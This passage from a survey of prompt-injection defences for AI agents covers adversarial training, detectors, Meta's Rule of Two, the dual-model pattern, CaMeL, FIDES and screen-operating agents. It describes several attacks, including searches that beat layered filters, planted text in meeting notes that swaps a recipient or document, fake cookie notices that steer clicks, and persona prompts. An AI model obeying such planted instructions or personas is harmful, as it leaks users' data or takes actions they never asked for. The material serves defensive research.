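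Training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of these tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40% to 15%. A model that often stops before finishing a task will also fail to carry out many injections, so part of its apparent security comes from completing less of any task. PIPETTE avoided this loss on the same model, which completed 41% of ordinary tasks afterwards.

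### Whether imperfect defences are worth having

Defenders can argue that a defence which takes hundreds of attempts to break is better than one which fails immediately, and the figures partly support this. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, which might deter a casual attacker or give a monitoring team time to notice. Nasr and colleagues themselves regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks.

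But the attacker may need to make that effort only once. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful series of attacks, 67% of the replays worked against the model that the series had originally beaten, and 12% worked against the other two models. So an attacker who has practised on the victim's product can send only the finished attack.

A second reply is that combining defences lets fewer attacks through. If a filter misses 20% of injections and the model follows 10% of those it reads, only 2% should succeed, provided the two kinds of failure are unrelated. That assumption fails when an attacker searches for text that beats both layers. In Nasr's tests, the search succeeded in 61% of scenarios against ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with the PIGuard filter, and in 64% against Meta SecAlign, a specially trained version of the same Llama, with the same filter. The extra training roughly doubled the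 median number of attempts, from 45 to 93, but did not lower the success rate. Layers work better when text that gets past one is more likely to fail at another, as happened in the LLMail-Inject email contest.

Developers also retrain their models, so a published attack may fail on the next version. *AutoPI* (2026) describes two recent efforts of this kind. GPT-Red trains an attacking model by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. The process for testing Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but no figures are available on how many it has covered.

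How the retraining works matters as much as how often it happens. Nasr and colleagues draw on a decade of research into image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks repeatedly failed and only training against attacks generated during training gave meaningful protection. Even then, the protection extended only to the kinds of attack used. PIPETTE generates its attacks against the original model, before the defensive training begins. A developer could run the attack tool again on the hardened model and repeat the cycle, but each repeat would require another full round of attacks and training.

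## System designs that limit what an injected agent can do

Filters and safety training are meant to stop a model from obeying planted instructions, but determined attackers have got past most of them. Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage. Ordinary software around the model enforces the limits, so an attacker can't remove them by persuading the model.

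### Combinations of access to avoid

Willison calls three features the "lethal trifecta" when they together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot relied on all three. Copilot had access to internal files, it read a stranger's email, and the data left through an image address in its reply.

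One tool can supply several of these features. An email tool gives an agent access to private data, and also to untrusted content, because anyone can write to the inbox. GitHub's official tool server for agents supplied all three, since it could read problem reports from strangers, read private code repositories and publish proposed changes. Users can also create the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, and Willison warns that the suppliers can't protect them from this.

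Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a similar limit for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule is broader than the lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete its user's files breaks the Rule of Two even if it cannot send anything out.

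Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer could let it read only emails from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or require a person to check any email to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. Each option removes something users would want. An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could search the web first and open private files later, but it must then lose the ability to communicate because its context may still contain planted text from the web.

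Neither rule protects the agent's answer to its user. Meta lists misinformation in a reply among the less serious harms that its rule doesn't prevent. Such harms can still matter, for example when planted text distorts a model's rating of a job applicant.

### Least privilege and human approval

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling what it may do there. For example, an agent that files expense claims needs to read the receipts in a mailbox and create claims, but it doesn't need to read the other emails. If its access is limited to those two actions, an attacker who hijacks it can misuse only them.

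The software can also ask the user to approve any risky action, such as sending an email. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) called this the best defence then available but expected it to work badly. People use assistants to avoid tedious work, and someone who has to approve everything will soon click "OK" without reading. Suppose a user gets 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. On average, the user will see one malicious request every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

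Willison argued this from experience and did not measure it, but Meta also lists blind confirmation as a way its rule can fail. A system could send users fewer requests by approving low-risk actions automatically, but attackers would then look for harmful actions that the system rates as low-risk.

### Separating the model that acts from the model that reads

In a 2023 post, Willison proposed using two models. The privileged model has the tools and takes instructions only from trusted sources, mainly the user. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them and stores untrusted text under variable names.

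If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it. The controller stores the email as variable 1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of variable 1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as variable 2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller show variable 2 to the user. The privileged model receives neither the email nor the summary, so a command in the email never reaches a model that can act on it.

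The controller may pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only when it can check that the output is harmless, for instance by confirming that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Willison himself called the design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat its purpose. The quarantined model's summary could also trick the user, for example with an instruction to paste encoded private data into a website.

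### The meeting notes

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, identified a further weakness in the two-model pattern and introduced a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example from the paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

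1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the notes.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns two values, a document name and an email address.
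4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, called a capability, showing where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the recipient and the document, then allows or blocks the action.

Now suppose that somebody else can edit the notes and has planted instructions in them. The table shows what those instructions can achieve.

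| Attacker's aim | Result under CaMeL |
|---|---|
| Delete files or send a second email | Fails, because the plan has no such step |
| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | Changes the address, but the policy can block the email or ask the user |
| Name a different document | Changes which document the agent sends, unless a policy forbids Bob to read it |
| Name a document that doesn't exist | Makes the task fail |

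The two-model pattern alone would not stop an attacker from replacing the address. The planted text would never reach the privileged model, but that model would still send the document to whatever address the quarantined model returned.

CaMeL's policy can't detect a false address from its source alone, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes. It needs other information, such as a list of known contacts. In Willison's account, the system can send to a known address without asking the user and can ask about an unknown one. If Bob is a new client, the system will ask even when the request is legitimate.

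A false document name is harder to catch. If the attacker names the salary file and its record lists only finance staff as readers, a policy can stop the agent from sending it to Bob. But if the attacker names an outdated contract that Bob may read, the recipient and the permissions both pass the policy's checks, and the agent sends Bob the wrong contract. Bob could be the attacker himself, since his address is already trusted.

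### What CaMeL guarantees

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish two kinds of protection. Control flow integrity means the planner alone decides which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means untrusted text can't manipulate the values those actions use. Separating the two models provides only control flow integrity, so CaMeL relies on the policies for data flow security.

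Control flow integrity doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. A filter may fail against a phrase it has never seen, but no phrase in the notes can add a step to a plan that the privileged model has already written. The guarantee does rest on several assumptions:

- The user's request and the developer's system prompt are trustworthy. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request breaks this assumption.
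- The tools that the developer marks as trusted really are.
- The interpreter works correctly and keeps accurate records of where values came from.

Protection against false values also requires someone to write suitable policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds such policies hard to think through. Even without an attack, a privileged model can misunderstand a request and write a bad plan.

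Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. Their software converts the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and tests it against rules such as

AG(send money → not (tainted recipient or tainted amount))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one derived from untrusted text. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes the violation to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only at the payment step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. However, the new check can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops, and it can't use facts known only at run time, such as whether an address is in the user's contacts.

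### Tracking labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system developed at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

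Two policies use these labels. The first allows an agent to take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The second allows it to send information through a channel only if everyone on that channel has permission to read that information. A developer can relax the first policy for particular values, such as by letting untrusted web text appear in a message's body but not determine its recipient.

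CaMeL's privileged model plans everything in advance, whereas the FIDES planner chooses one action at a time. The planner receives trusted results as they arrive, while the software hides untrusted ones in variables. It can also query a quarantined model, whose answer must have a fixed form. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model can return yes or no, and the planner then decides whether to continue. An attacker could cause a false "yes" but couldn't fit a command into it. The time and guests still come from the email, so an attacker could also choose those.

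FIDES prevents an agent from copying secret data directly to people who aren't allowed to read it, but it does not prevent them from inferring secrets from the agent's actions. If an agent posts a public notice only when a confidential report mentions layoffs, the notice reveals something about the report without quoting it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would stop an agent from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading private data.

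### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the agent benchmark AgentDojo. A fixed injection succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent and never against FIDES with its policies switched on, after the researchers removed cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real developer would not know the attacks in advance and would have to predict which fields attackers can write to.

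The next table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack. The basic agent has the same policies as FIDES but cannot hide untrusted text from its planner.

| Environment | No defence | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

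The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies. Average task completion across the four environments falls from 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policies are meant to stop payments that depend on untrusted text. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or calling tools it didn't need. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

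Ma and colleagues independently tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another system that restricts an agent's actions, on five models. In at least nine of the ten combinations, their fixed and revised attacks each succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. Task completion without an attack ranged from 26.3% to 66.7%, so how much usefulness is lost depends heavily on the system and the model. It also depends on the policies. Agents completed few of their users' tasks under the strict policies that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote for CaMeL.

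CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary agent. Its privileged model has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes code to handle that output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks left out the output format. Its researchers had to add it for every tool, which they regard as a modest, one-time job.

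### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard normally looks at the screen after every action. CaMeL's planner can't do this, because the screen may contain planted text. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program with branches for whatever the agent might find, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. A quarantined model describes the screen, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo.

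The paper reports that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. A task counted as solved if any of five plans worked, which assumes that somebody can recognise the successful one. With a single plan, the share was 28.4%. With the small model UI-TARS, the defended agent solved 29.0% of the full benchmark when any of three plans could succeed, and would have solved about 22% with a single plan. The undefended agent solved 24.4% in one attempt.

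The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the whole history again at every step.

Control flow integrity does not prevent an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The agent's plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's website without departing from its plan. Comparing the screen with the page's code caught this trick in one type of advert but not in another. Asking a second model to check the click also failed, unless that model was so strict that it interfered with ordinary tasks.

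The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. A call to an email tool includes a recipient that software can check, but a click at the same coordinates could close a notice or delete a file. To apply such policies, the software would first have to determine what each click does.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to these designs is that useful agents often have to act on what they read. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks on a to-do list, nobody can write the full plan before reading the list. Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks mostly specify the whole task in the user's prompt, which makes isolation look more practical than it is. None of the eight defences they tested combined security, usefulness and speed. Defences that controlled an agent's actions cost up to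 three times as much as no defence, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

FIDES reduced the number of completed tasks most in AgentDojo's banking and Slack suites. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

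One reply is that the planner often needs very little of the untrusted text, perhaps only a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list of actions. Foerster and colleagues add that a capable planner can anticipate more situations than people expect, and their results on OSWorld partly support this. But neither limiting the text nor planning ahead helps with a to-do list that could contain anything.

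Other designers accept the limitation. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns restrict agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" in return for better security. This trade-off is reasonable for an agent that only pays invoices, but it doesn't remove the limitation for a general assistant, which may have to act on genuine approvals that arrive by email.

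### Why these designs do little against persona splitting

All of these designs trust the user and treat outside text as the threat. In persona splitting, the user is the attacker, so the prompt goes straight to the privileged model as a legitimate request. Approval requests don't stop the attack because the attacker would approve them.

These designs control tool calls, but a user who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only a written answer. Costa and colleagues explicitly treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so FIDES checks its policies only before tool calls. A model could answer as an unrestricted persona without breaking any of those policies.

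Least privilege helps when a persona prompt targets an agent's tools. If a customer persuades a shop's assistant to play a manager who can approve any refund, the payment software can still reject a refund larger than the order. When a persona prompt is meant to make the model write forbidden text, the developer has to rely on safety training and on filters that check the answer.
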